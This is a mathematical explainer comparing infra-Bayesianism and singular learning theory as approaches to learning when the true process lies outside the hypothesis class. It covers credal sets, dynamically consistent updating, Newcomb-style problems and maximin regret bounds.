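# Learning When No Hypothesis Is True: Infra-Bayesianism and Singular Learning Theory Compared

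## When the true process is missing from the hypothesis class

A learning problem is *non-realizable* (statisticians also say "unrealizable" or "misspecified") when the process that produces the data is not among the hypotheses the learner can represent. Nearly all practical problems are non-realizable. For example, people forecast rainfall, share prices and the next word of a sentence with models that nobody believes are exactly right. Much of Bayesian learning theory nevertheless assumes that the true process is among the learner's hypotheses.

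Two bodies of mathematics address the problem. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe and his students, keeps ordinary hypotheses and calculates which of them a Bayesian learner settles on. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began in 2020, replaces ordinary hypotheses with partial descriptions of the world and has the agent plan for the worst case they allow. Singular learning theory deals with prediction from independent samples, which the learner's beliefs don't affect, whereas infra-Bayesianism deals with action in an environment that may react to the agent and may contain someone who predicts it.

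### One coin, three hypotheses

A learner tosses a coin of unknown bias and considers three hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. These three are the learner's *hypothesis class*. The *prior* is the weight on each hypothesis before any data arrive, say one third each, and the *posterior* is the weight afterwards. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the first toss lands heads, the weights become about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. The learner then forecasts the next toss by averaging the three probabilities of heads by their current weights, which gives 0.62.

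*Log loss*, the usual penalty for such forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, a forecaster who gave heads 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* D(q||p) is the average extra log loss from forecasting with p instead of q when the data come from q. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the average extra loss per toss is 0.029 bits for the 0.5 hypothesis and 0.151 bits for the 0.8 hypothesis. *Regret* is how far a learner falls short of some comparison, often the best member of the class. If the learner's loss is 101 bits and the best hypothesis's loss is 100, the regret is one bit.

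For this learner, a coin with bias 0.8 is realizable and a coin with bias 0.6 is not. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) treats the hypothesis class as a set of candidates for the true process in the realizable case. In the non-realizable case, the true process can be anything, and the class is only a set of forecasters to compare the learner against.

Realizability matters to a Bayesian because it bounds the learner's loss. If the truth is in the class and has prior weight c, the learner's expected total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most log(1/c). To see why, note that the probability the learner gives to a sequence of tosses is a weighted sum over the hypotheses. One term is c times the true probability and the others cannot be negative, so the learner gives every sequence at least c times its true probability. Taking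 logarithms and averaging gives the bound. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) states this for any countable class.

When c = 1/3, the bound on the sum over all tosses is 1.58 bits, however many there are. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is about 20 bits. Since the sum stays finite over an infinite run, the learner's forecasts have to converge to the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) covers the deterministic case, in which the probabilities the learner gives to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/c).

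With c = 0 the right-hand side is infinite, and an infinite upper bound on a loss is no bound at all.

### What survives when the truth has no weight

Ryabko derives a version of the inequality that holds even when the truth is not in the mixture. Whatever process generates the data, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of that hypothesis. Ryabko warns that this takes some getting used to, because the constant does not depend on the process. For the 60% coin, the learner's expected total loss is at most 1.58 bits more than that of the 0.5 hypothesis, the best of the three. But however much data the learner sees, the 0.5 hypothesis still loses 0.029 bits per toss against the truth, which adds up to 29 bits in a thousand tosses and 290 in ten thousand.

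Hutter also treats an easier case, where the true process is outside the class but close to a hypothesis inside it. If the total divergence between the two over the entire sequence stays below some constant, the earlier bound holds with that constant added. This condition fails when the hypothesis has a coin's bias wrong by a fixed amount, because the total divergence then grows with every toss.

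Sometimes no single hypothesis stays best. Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from a uniform prior over all coin biases, says that after k heads in n tosses, the next toss is heads with probability (k+1)/(n+2). Suppose the tosses come in blocks, each twice as long as the last, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After these fifteen tosses the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, but the next sixteen tosses are all heads. The frequency of heads keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds, and the forecasts always lag behind it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy said that guarantees for a misspecified prior exist if the process is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stationary long-run pattern, but that realistic environments don't behave this way. Singular learning theory assumes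 independent samples from one fixed distribution, which do settle in this way, so it doesn't cover processes like the doubling blocks.

In a harsher result, Ryabko shows that for some classes a forecaster exists whose average regret against the best member vanishes, but every Bayesian combination of the members has regret that grows in proportion to time. Such a class must be uncountable, because the inequality above limits regret only against hypotheses with positive prior weight, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many. He advises choosing a class large enough to contain the process that generates the data, even if no forecaster can then do well on the whole class.

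### Why the class cannot simply grow

This advice is sensible but has limits. One is that the class cannot contain everything. Ryabko gives the standard argument that, for any rule for forecasting binary data, there is a sequence in which every symbol is one the rule considered no more likely than the other. On that sequence the forecaster loses at least one bit per symbol, which is no better than guessing.

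An ambitious compromise, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is to include every computable hypothesis. Hutter argues that realizability then becomes a very weak assumption, since all valid physical theories are computable to any accuracy. Even if he is right, no computer can run the resulting mixture. A learner that somebody could build has to use hypotheses that take less computation than the learner itself, and the world doesn't meet that condition. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the August 2020 forum post in which Appel (under the name Diffractor) and Kosoy launched their theory, starts from this problem. Kosoy said in her interview with AXRP that a Bayesian agent has "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every one of its hypotheses has low computational complexity.

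The difficulty so far is one of size, which a big enough computer might make negligible. The other two difficulties don't shrink with more computing power. An agent that acts in the physical world is part of that world, so a complete hypothesis about the world would have to include the agent, and a larger agent has more of itself to model. In the same interview, Kosoy argues against such a hypothesis using the familiar paradox of prediction, in which an agent that is told what it is about to do may do the opposite.

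The remaining difficulty comes from other agents, and game theorists call it the *grain of truth* problem. Each player's prior should give at least some weight to what the other player really does, but this is hard to arrange. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who play a known game repeatedly and would both like to achieve low regret. Neither knows the other's strategy, and each assumes that it lies in some class H. However, a strategy that does well against everything in H may itself fall outside H, and then whoever faces it has the wrong class. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, suppose H contains the strategies that choose each move with a fixed probability. Bob assumes that Alice uses one of these, so he counts her moves and plays the best reply to the most frequent one. His play now depends on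 her past moves, so his strategy is not in Alice's H. Adding counting strategies to H doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to those may fall outside the larger class.

Some classes escape the regress. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, construct one that contains the Bayesian players who learn over it. They use a *reflective oracle*, an idealized source of answers about the behavior of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They show that where the grain of truth property holds, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching strategy alone. They concede that all players must use the same oracle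 and that it is hard to see what would justify this. The construction reads as an existence proof that mutual realizability isn't contradictory, but strangers have no reason to share an oracle. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the search for a general and natural class open. They add that realizability also fails when Bob can predict Alice's actions, or when the two run similar source code.

### Asking for less

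If the class cannot contain the true process, we can drop the assumption that it does and accept a weaker guarantee. Under an *agnostic guarantee*, a learner does nearly as well as the best member of the class, even if no member is true. Ryabko's inequality is such a guarantee for log loss and hypotheses with positive prior weight. It is easy to obtain in forecasting because a forecaster can score every hypothesis on the same data, including the hypotheses it didn't follow. An agent that acts sees only what its own actions led to, not what other actions would have led to. If its early actions changed the environment, it may also be unable to copy the better strategy by the time it finds out which one that was.

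Kosoy and Pathak list ways that learning gets harder when the true process is missing from the hypothesis class. Even in supervised learning, where the learner sees correct answers, some natural problems are computationally easy in the realizable case and intractable in the agnostic one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by acting, agnostic learning usually takes an infeasible amount of data. In bandit problems (repeated choice among options, or "arms", with unknown payoffs), guarantees exist for small sets of policies, but the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and there are impossibility results for infinite sets.

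The alternative is to include a true hypothesis that describes the process only partially. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with no claim about the odd ones. This hypothesis is still true if the odd bits are very complicated, or even uncomputable. Daniel Filan, the host, asked why one shouldn't average all the distributions that fit this description, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy answered that the average is again a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits, which the learner has no basis for predicting.

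In Kosoy and Pathak's setup, the class contains a true hypothesis, but each hypothesis only partially specifies the world, and an adversary may choose any behaviour consistent with the true one. The learner is measured against a strategy chosen with knowledge of the true hypothesis but not of the adversary's choices. This still assumes realizability, but as a much weaker claim about the world. How much weaker depends on how the class is designed. "Anything may happen" is a partial hypothesis that is always true, but its guarantee is useless. The approach is useful only where the world has some regularity that the learner can state exactly and that is strong enough to act on.

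Singular learning theory is closer to agnostic learning, since its reference point is the best distribution in the class. But an agnostic guarantee covers every possible truth at once, while Watanabe's formulas describe what happens for one given pair of truth and model as the sample grows.

### Where the two programmes came from

Watanabe's singular learning theory began with a defect in textbook statistics. The classical theorems require that different parameters give different distributions, and that any small change of the parameter changes the distribution. Models that satisfy this and a matching condition on the curvature of the loss are *regular*, and the rest are *singular*. Neural networks are singular. In many of them, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent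 Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) traces the failure of these conditions to latent variables and hierarchical structure, and presents regular theory as a very special case of singular theory. In the general theory, the learning coefficient replaces half the parameter count. The theory was not originally developed to handle non-realizability. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) lists a realizable truth among the theory's standard assumptions, and needs an additional condition to do without it.

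For years, only Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, worked on singular learning theory. Researchers have only recently applied it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, recalls Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asking him what the theory could contribute to alignment. He first answered that he didn't think it was useful. By mid-2023 he had changed his mind and sketched a programme for studying how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others took the programme further.

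Infra-Bayesianism began as alignment research. Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted formal guarantees for the behaviour of learning agents, and theorems that assume realizability could not provide them for an agent that is part of the world it learns about. Kosoy and Appel (Diffractor) describe five months of joint work that grew out of her scattered posts on "incomplete models". Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote the text and fleshed out the proofs. They built on imprecise probability, which was already in use in mathematical economics. It lets a person who is unsure about rain hold an interval of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.45, instead of a single number. With more than two possible outcomes, the interval becomes a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The new step was to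 build a theory of reinforcement learning on such sets.

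## Infra-Bayesian beliefs: hypotheses that describe the environment only in part

A credal set lets an agent use partial knowledge of a probability without making up an exact value. For example, a commuter might know that her train is on time with probability 0.9, but only that her bus is on time with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. Her uncertainty within that interval is *Knightian* (after the economist Frank Knight), meaning she assigns no probabilities to the values in it.

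Infra-Bayesian agents value an action by its *lower expectation*, the smallest expected payoff over all the distributions in the credal set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write it as E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], where f is the payoff and μ ranges over the distributions in the credal set Ψ. If arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late 0, the train has a lower expectation of 0.9 and the bus 0.5, so the commuter takes the train. Choosing the action with the best worst case is called *maximin*.

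Because a credal set is closed and convex, it includes its endpoints and every average of its members. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads either at most a quarter of the time or at least three quarters of the time. The smallest credal set covering both cases also contains the fair coin, which he has ruled out. Including the fair coin does no harm for a single bet, because an average of two distributions never has a lower expected payoff than the worse of the two. If he wants to keep the two cases apart, he can treat them as separate hypotheses.

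In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a *partial hypothesis* M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. The true environment θ gives a probability distribution θ(h)(a) over the next observation for every history h and action a. It is *consistent* with M if θ(h)(a) lies in M(a) for every h and a. Within those limits, the distribution can depend on the history in any way. The bus may be on time with probability 0.95 on dry days and 0.5 on wet ones, or it may become less punctual each time the commuter takes it. Both environments are consistent with her hypothesis, but an environment is ruled out if the probability drops to 0.4 after even one possible history. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe objects fairly well with fixed probabilities but can describe people only with credal sets, since people may react to what the robot did before.

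Under the partial hypothesis, the probability that the bus is on time may change every day, so a year of punctual buses doesn't narrow the interval for tomorrow's bus. A Bayesian with a uniform prior between 0.5 and 0.95, by contrast, would normally assume that the bus has one fixed reliability and estimate it from the record. The infra-Bayesian agent learns by comparing hypotheses instead, and several of them can be true at once. If the bus is on time with probability 0.93 every day, the commuter's hypothesis is true, but so is a narrower one with the interval from 0.92 to 0.95, under which the bus is a better choice than the train.

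### Mixtures with and without weights

There are two ways to combine these hypotheses, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls classical and Knightian mixtures. In a classical mixture, each hypothesis has a weight, and the value of an action is the weighted average of its lower expectations. With equal weights on the wide and narrow hypotheses, the bus is worth (0.5 + 0.92)/2 = 0.71. In a Knightian mixture, the agent pools all the distributions without weights and takes the worst, so the bus is worth 0.5, the same as under the wide hypothesis alone. The commuter would switch to the bus under a classical mixture once the narrow hypothesis had a weight above about 0.95, but she would never switch under a Knightian mixture.

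An infra-Bayesian prior is typically a classical mixture of partial hypotheses. It assigns probabilities to the hypotheses but leaves Knightian uncertainty within each one. This can be reasonable because an agent may have a reason to favour simple hypotheses but no basis for weighing the possibilities that a simple hypothesis leaves open.

### An urn that reverses the plan

Choosing a plan in advance with a credal set is straightforward, but revising the set after an observation is not. For example, suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or black, receiving 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong.

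Let β be the share of black balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The share of yellow balls is then 2/3 − β. An agent that plans to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever β is. An agent that plans to bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which may be as low as 1/3, so black is the better plan.

Now suppose the ball is not yellow. The obvious update applies Bayes's rule separately to every distribution in the credal set. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + β), which is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black becomes β/(1/3 + β), which is between 0 and 2/3. A bet on red now has a lower expectation of 1/3, and a bet on black has a lower expectation of 0. The agent therefore drops its plan and bets on red, even though the plan already allowed for what it has learned. An update rule that avoids such reversals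 is *dynamically consistent*.

The problem arises because conditioning throws away the yellow payoff. A bet on black does worst when the urn has no black balls, but two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow, so the plan had a good chance of winning anyway. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of the yellow payoff in a separate number. An *affine measure* (or a-measure) is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. Under this pair, the value of a payoff f is λE_μ[f] + b. This λ is unrelated to the learning coefficient of singular learning theory, which Watanabe also writes as λ.

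An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures in which the worst member determines the value of each payoff. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the set is scaled so that a constant payoff of 0 has value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every member has λ = 1 and b = 0. The full definition also requires the set to be closed and convex, and to contain every pair that could be added without changing the worst-case value of any payoff. Two different infradistributions therefore assign different values to at least one payoff.

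After an observation, the agent changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 on the histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others, so μL is the part of μ that remains. The function g gives the payoff on the histories that the observation rules out, and λμ((1 − L)g) is what those histories contributed to the expected payoff. The agent then renormalizes by subtracting the new value of the payoff 0 from every b and dividing everything by the difference between the values of the payoffs 1 and 0. Neither step changes the ranking of actions.

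In the urn, the distribution with black share β becomes a measure with weight 1/3 on red and β on black, and b is 2/3 − β. A bet on black is worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 and a bet on red is worth 1 − β, both the same as before the draw. Renormalization changes nothing here because the worst-case values of the payoffs 0 and 1 are still 0 and 1. The table compares the two updates in the two most extreme urns.

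| Stage and bet | No black balls | No yellow balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Before the draw, black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Each distribution conditioned separately, red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each distribution conditioned separately, black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Yellow payoff carried in b, red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow payoff carried in b, black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

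Two urns are enough because the update is linear and so creates no new corners in the set. Aryal and colleagues use this in their program, which stores only the corners.

### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

The drawback of this repair is that the agent's updated beliefs depend on payoffs as well as evidence. Suppose yellow pays 0 instead of 1. Then b stays at 0, betting on red guarantees 1/3, and betting on black guarantees nothing, so the agent bets on red both before and after the draw. It has the same information about the urn as when yellow paid 1, but it makes a different bet because of what a yellow ball would have paid. A credal set represents the claim that the true distribution is somewhere inside it. After an update, the infradistribution also contains information about payoffs, so it is no longer purely a description of the world.

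It can even depend on what the agent would have done. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, describe a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

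Suppose the coin lands heads. In this branch alone, the two answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But if the agent would have said "tails" on tails, b is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better worst case (0.5 against 0.25). If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, b is 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and "heads" has the better worst case (0.25 against 0). In both cases the agent does what it would have chosen in advance, given the rest of its plan.

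The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993.

### Bayes's rule as a special case

For an ordinary Bayesian, whose belief is a set with one member, (μ, 0), the payoff g on the excluded histories doesn't matter. After the first step, a payoff f is worth μ(Lf) + μ((1 − L)g), where μ(·) is the expected value under μ. The payoff 0 is worth μ((1 − L)g), so subtracting its value removes g. The difference between the values of 1 and 0 is μ(L), the probability of the observation. Dividing by it gives μ(Lf)/μ(L), the conditional expectation from Bayes's rule. When the set has several members, the same number is subtracted for all of them, so g generally doesn't cancel.

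A classical mixture of one-member sets is also a one-member set, so the learner with three coin hypotheses is a trivial infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues used this fact to check their program, which made the same choices as a standard Bayesian agent.

For a classical mixture of partial hypotheses, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and then reweights them, as in Bayes's rule. But the multiplier for each weight is the gap between the values of 1 and 0, which is a probability only when the hypothesis is precise. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the urn hypothesis above and to a precise one with a third of the balls in each colour, then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. For the precise hypothesis, the multiplier is 2/3 whatever yellow pays. For the partial hypothesis, it is 1 if yellow pays 1 and 1/3 if yellow pays 0. The weight of the partial hypothesis therefore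 rises from 1/2 to 3/5 if yellow pays 1 and falls to 1/3 if yellow pays 0. The weights reflect how much is at stake under each hypothesis as well as how well it predicted the observation.

### Newcomb's problem

So far the environment has responded only to what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, it responds to the agent's policy. In Aryal and colleagues' version, a transparent box holds $1, and a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If it predicts that the agent will take both, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent chooses after the predictor has acted. Taking only the opaque box yields $10 or nothing, depending on the prediction, and taking both yields $11 or $1.

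Taking both boxes yields 1 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was, but agents who take both usually find the opaque box empty. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α. The predictor then predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), and the agent's expected payoff is 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p. The expected payoff increases with p if α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box yields 9 on average and always taking both yields 2.

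Infra-Bayesian theory accommodates this by letting a hypothesis assign a set of distributions to each whole policy, rather than to each action. Aryal and colleagues' agent picks the better policy at every accuracy. However, they give it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn, and each policy leads to a single distribution, so it has no worst case to consider. The agent succeeds because it evaluates policies. *Updateless decision theory*, which also chooses a whole policy in advance, would succeed too, so Newcomb's problem alone is no argument for sets of distributions. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), a reader asked why one shouldn't just add updateless decision theory to ordinary Bayesianism, and the reply was that realizability is the main reason.

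Worst-case reasoning does matter when the agent has only ordinary environments, in which outcomes depend on actions. One such environment contains a fixed prediction of one-boxing and another contains a fixed prediction of two-boxing. Under plain maximin over the two, the agent takes both boxes, because the worst case is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. Diffractor and Vanessa fix this with the *Nirvana trick*, which gives an enormous reward to an agent that contradicts the fixed prediction. The worst case for any policy is then an environment whose prediction is correct. One-boxing is now worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1, so the agent takes one box.

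The trick fails if a wrongly predicted agent never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. A traveller he expects not to pay is left to die in the desert and cannot prove him wrong. That death is the worst case for both policies, so maximin over the two environments is indifferent between paying and not paying. A hypothesis that maps whole policies to outcomes still handles the case correctly. Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through several such problems and ends with a theorem relating optimality in the translated problem to optimality in the original under a condition called *pseudocausality*, which roughly excludes cases like the hitchhiker's.

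### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main argument for maximin is that it provides a guarantee. If the environment is consistent with the hypothesis, the agent's expected payoff is at least the lower expectation of its plan, whatever happens in the part the hypothesis leaves open. Valuing plans by their best case provides no such guarantee.

Gelb illustrates the benefit in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. It asks a player one of the questions, and the player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and assumes that his bet doesn't affect either. Whatever that distribution is, one answer to the question he hears has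 a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But Omega foresees his bets and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. Every way of betting loses money on average in the worst case, so she declines.

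Refusing is her best option only if Omega can foresee everything she might do. If she answered by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time and gain 5 cents per round. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately exclude this option by using deterministic policies, because a private source of randomness is a further assumption about the world. They treat any random number generator, which may be biased or insecure, as part of the environment.

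Critics object that most of what people can't control isn't hostile. Suppose an agent knows nothing for certain about a sequence of bits but suspects that ones are a little more common than zeros. If its hypothesis allows every distribution, it will refuse any bet on the next bit that could lose money, even at very favourable odds. The natural reply is that this hypothesis leaves out the agent's suspicion. If the agent instead adopts the hypothesis that each bit is a one with probability at least 0.5, a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 on a one has a worst-case expected gain of 0.1, so the agent takes it. This reply works only if the agent will turn its suspicion into a definite bound.

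An unlikely catastrophe need not stop the agent from choosing between actions either. Suppose the agent gives a 5% weight to the hypothesis that a meteor will kill it whatever it does. In a classical mixture, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect the choice. In a Knightian mixture, the meteor would be the worst case for every action, and the agent would ignore every other hypothesis. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties the designer gives weights to.

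Appel and Kosoy also compare the learner with every true hypothesis in its class, so it has to do about as well as the most favourable of them allows. A commuter whose only hypothesis about the bus is the wide interval will always take the train. If her class also contains the narrow interval and the bus stays within it, a good learner has to average about 0.92 per trip in the long run, which is more than the train provides. Pessimism still hurts performance when a rare danger has no probability assigned to it. In a mostly safe environment, Aryal and colleagues' agent, which had Knightian uncertainty about a trap, had much higher regret than Bayesian agents with accurate priors.

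## What infra-Bayesian learners are guaranteed, and at what cost

An agent that knows which partial hypothesis is true can take the action with the best lower expectation and earn at least that much on average. A learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true and loses reward while it finds out. Appel and Kosoy measure this loss by *maximin regret*. For a partial hypothesis M, let f^M(a) be the lower expectation of the reward for action a, and let max f^M be its value for the best action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, the regret of a learner π is

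REG(π, M, T) = max { T · max f^M − E[r₁ + … + r_T] }, over all environments θ consistent with M,

where r_t is the reward in round t when π interacts with θ. Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses *learnable* if some learner keeps this regret below a constant multiple of T^p, with p less than 1, for every M in the class. The average shortfall per round then goes to zero.

The bound holds for each hypothesis separately, so the most favourable true one determines how well the learner must do. For the commuter, that is the narrow interval for the bus, so over 1,000 trips a good learner has to come close to 920 on-time arrivals, compared with the 900 that the train guarantees. Someone who knew the bus's exact reliability was 0.93 would expect 930, but the extra 10 don't count as regret unless the class contains an even narrower true hypothesis.

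This standard can drop abruptly. If the bus's reliability falls to 0.6 on just one of the 1,000 days, the narrow hypothesis is false and the guarantee for the whole period falls to about 900. The learner's actual reward may hardly change, but the theorem no longer guarantees more than about 900.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces this measure for bandit problems and gives an equivalent description as a zero-sum game between the learner and an adversary who picks from the credal sets. The benchmark is what the learner could guarantee itself in this game if it knew the adversary's options.

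### Why not compare with the best action in hindsight?

A learner facing an adversary is usually compared with the best single action in hindsight, which is the action that would have earned the most if the learner had always taken it and the adversary's moves had stayed the same. Kosoy calls this a relatively "modest" goal, because it ignores how the adversary would have reacted to different play. The goal is achievable for bandits with few arms.

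Low hindsight regret stops being achievable in problems that take several steps. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem giving a family of environments in which hindsight regret grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. To see how this could happen, suppose that each episode consists of twenty choices between left and right. The adversary secretly fixes one sequence of choices for all episodes, and at the end of each episode it gives a reward of 1 if the learner followed that sequence and 0 otherwise. The best policy in hindsight earns 1 in every episode, but a learner has to search through about a million sequences to find it.

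Maximin regret removes the difficulty by lowering the benchmark. If the adversary can withhold all reward, no policy can guarantee more than 0, so the benchmark is 0 and every learner has zero regret. This seems reasonable if the rewards really are arbitrary. But if the secret sequence is a stable fact about the world, the learner has missed a large reward, which counts as a loss in the theory only if the class contains a hypothesis that describes the sequence.

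### Estimating, then deciding

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm alternates between forming an estimate M̂ of how the environment will respond to each action and using that estimate to choose an action. Dylan Foster and colleagues developed this approach for ordinary hypotheses, along with a number called the *decision-estimation coefficient*. A good action should either earn close to the best reward or produce information that separates the remaining hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner must give up when it can't do both.

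To apply this to credal sets, we need to know when an estimate conflicts with a hypothesis. The underlying measure is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is half the sum of (√μ(o) − √ν(o))² over all outcomes o. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Appel and Kosoy extend it to a one-sided distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of [ min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν) ]

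The distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. If the estimated probability that the bus is on time is 0.93, the distance from this estimate to the wide interval is zero because the interval contains 0.93. The squared distance from the interval to the estimate is 0.13 because the interval also contains 0.5. Under a symmetric distance, a true hypothesis would therefore count as badly wrong just because it is vague.

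The robust version of the coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy call the *fuzzy* decision-estimation coefficient, is

dec(ε) = min over p, max over w, of E[max f^M − f^M̂(a)], subject to E[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

Here p is the learner's distribution over actions, and w gives each hypothesis a weight, with the weights summing to at most one. The expectations average over actions a drawn from p and hypotheses M weighted by w. A hypothesis close to the estimate can have full weight. One whose squared distance is twice the limit can still have a weight of one half, so the learner can't ignore it completely.

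Suppose the commuter estimates that the bus is on time with probability 0.6. The wide hypothesis is at distance zero and the narrow one at a squared distance of 0.078. If she takes the bus with probability p, she expects to lose 0.3p per trip compared with always taking the train. If the narrow hypothesis is true, she forgoes another 0.02. Taking the bus more often makes it easier to tell whether the narrow hypothesis is true, which reduces the weight that hypothesis can have. At ε = 0.01 the best p is about 0.009, so she takes the bus about once every 110 trips. At ε = 0.1 the best p is 0, because a possible gain of 0.02 doesn't justify the trials. Since ε shrinks as the number of rounds grows, exploration becomes worthwhile for a learner with enough time to benefit from it.

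The main theorem bounds regret by

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

where δ is the probability that the estimator fails. The number β limits the estimator's total inaccuracy, as measured by the squared one-sided distance to any true hypothesis. The number α limits how far it overestimates rewards in total. For ordinary hypotheses an accurate estimator can't overestimate rewards by much, but for partial ones it can. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true hypothesis under which an arm returns at least 0.7. If the arm always returns 0.8 and the estimate is always 0.9, the estimate agrees perfectly with the hypothesis and is still too high on every round.

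Their estimator controls both numbers by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds are far from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. No bettor can hold more than this total, so none can profit indefinitely, and the odds can't stay far from a true hypothesis. Another bettor makes money whenever the odds are too optimistic about rewards, which limits α in the same way.

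For a finite class of |H| hypotheses, β is at most ln(2|H|/δ). With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 19. The bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating, so using credal sets weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly at this stage. The overestimate α grows with √T.

For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many representative hypotheses and enlarge each one's credal set slightly. The enlarged hypothesis is then true whenever one of its close neighbours is true. An ordinary hypothesis can't be enlarged this way because it is a single distribution.

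### What the bounds amount to

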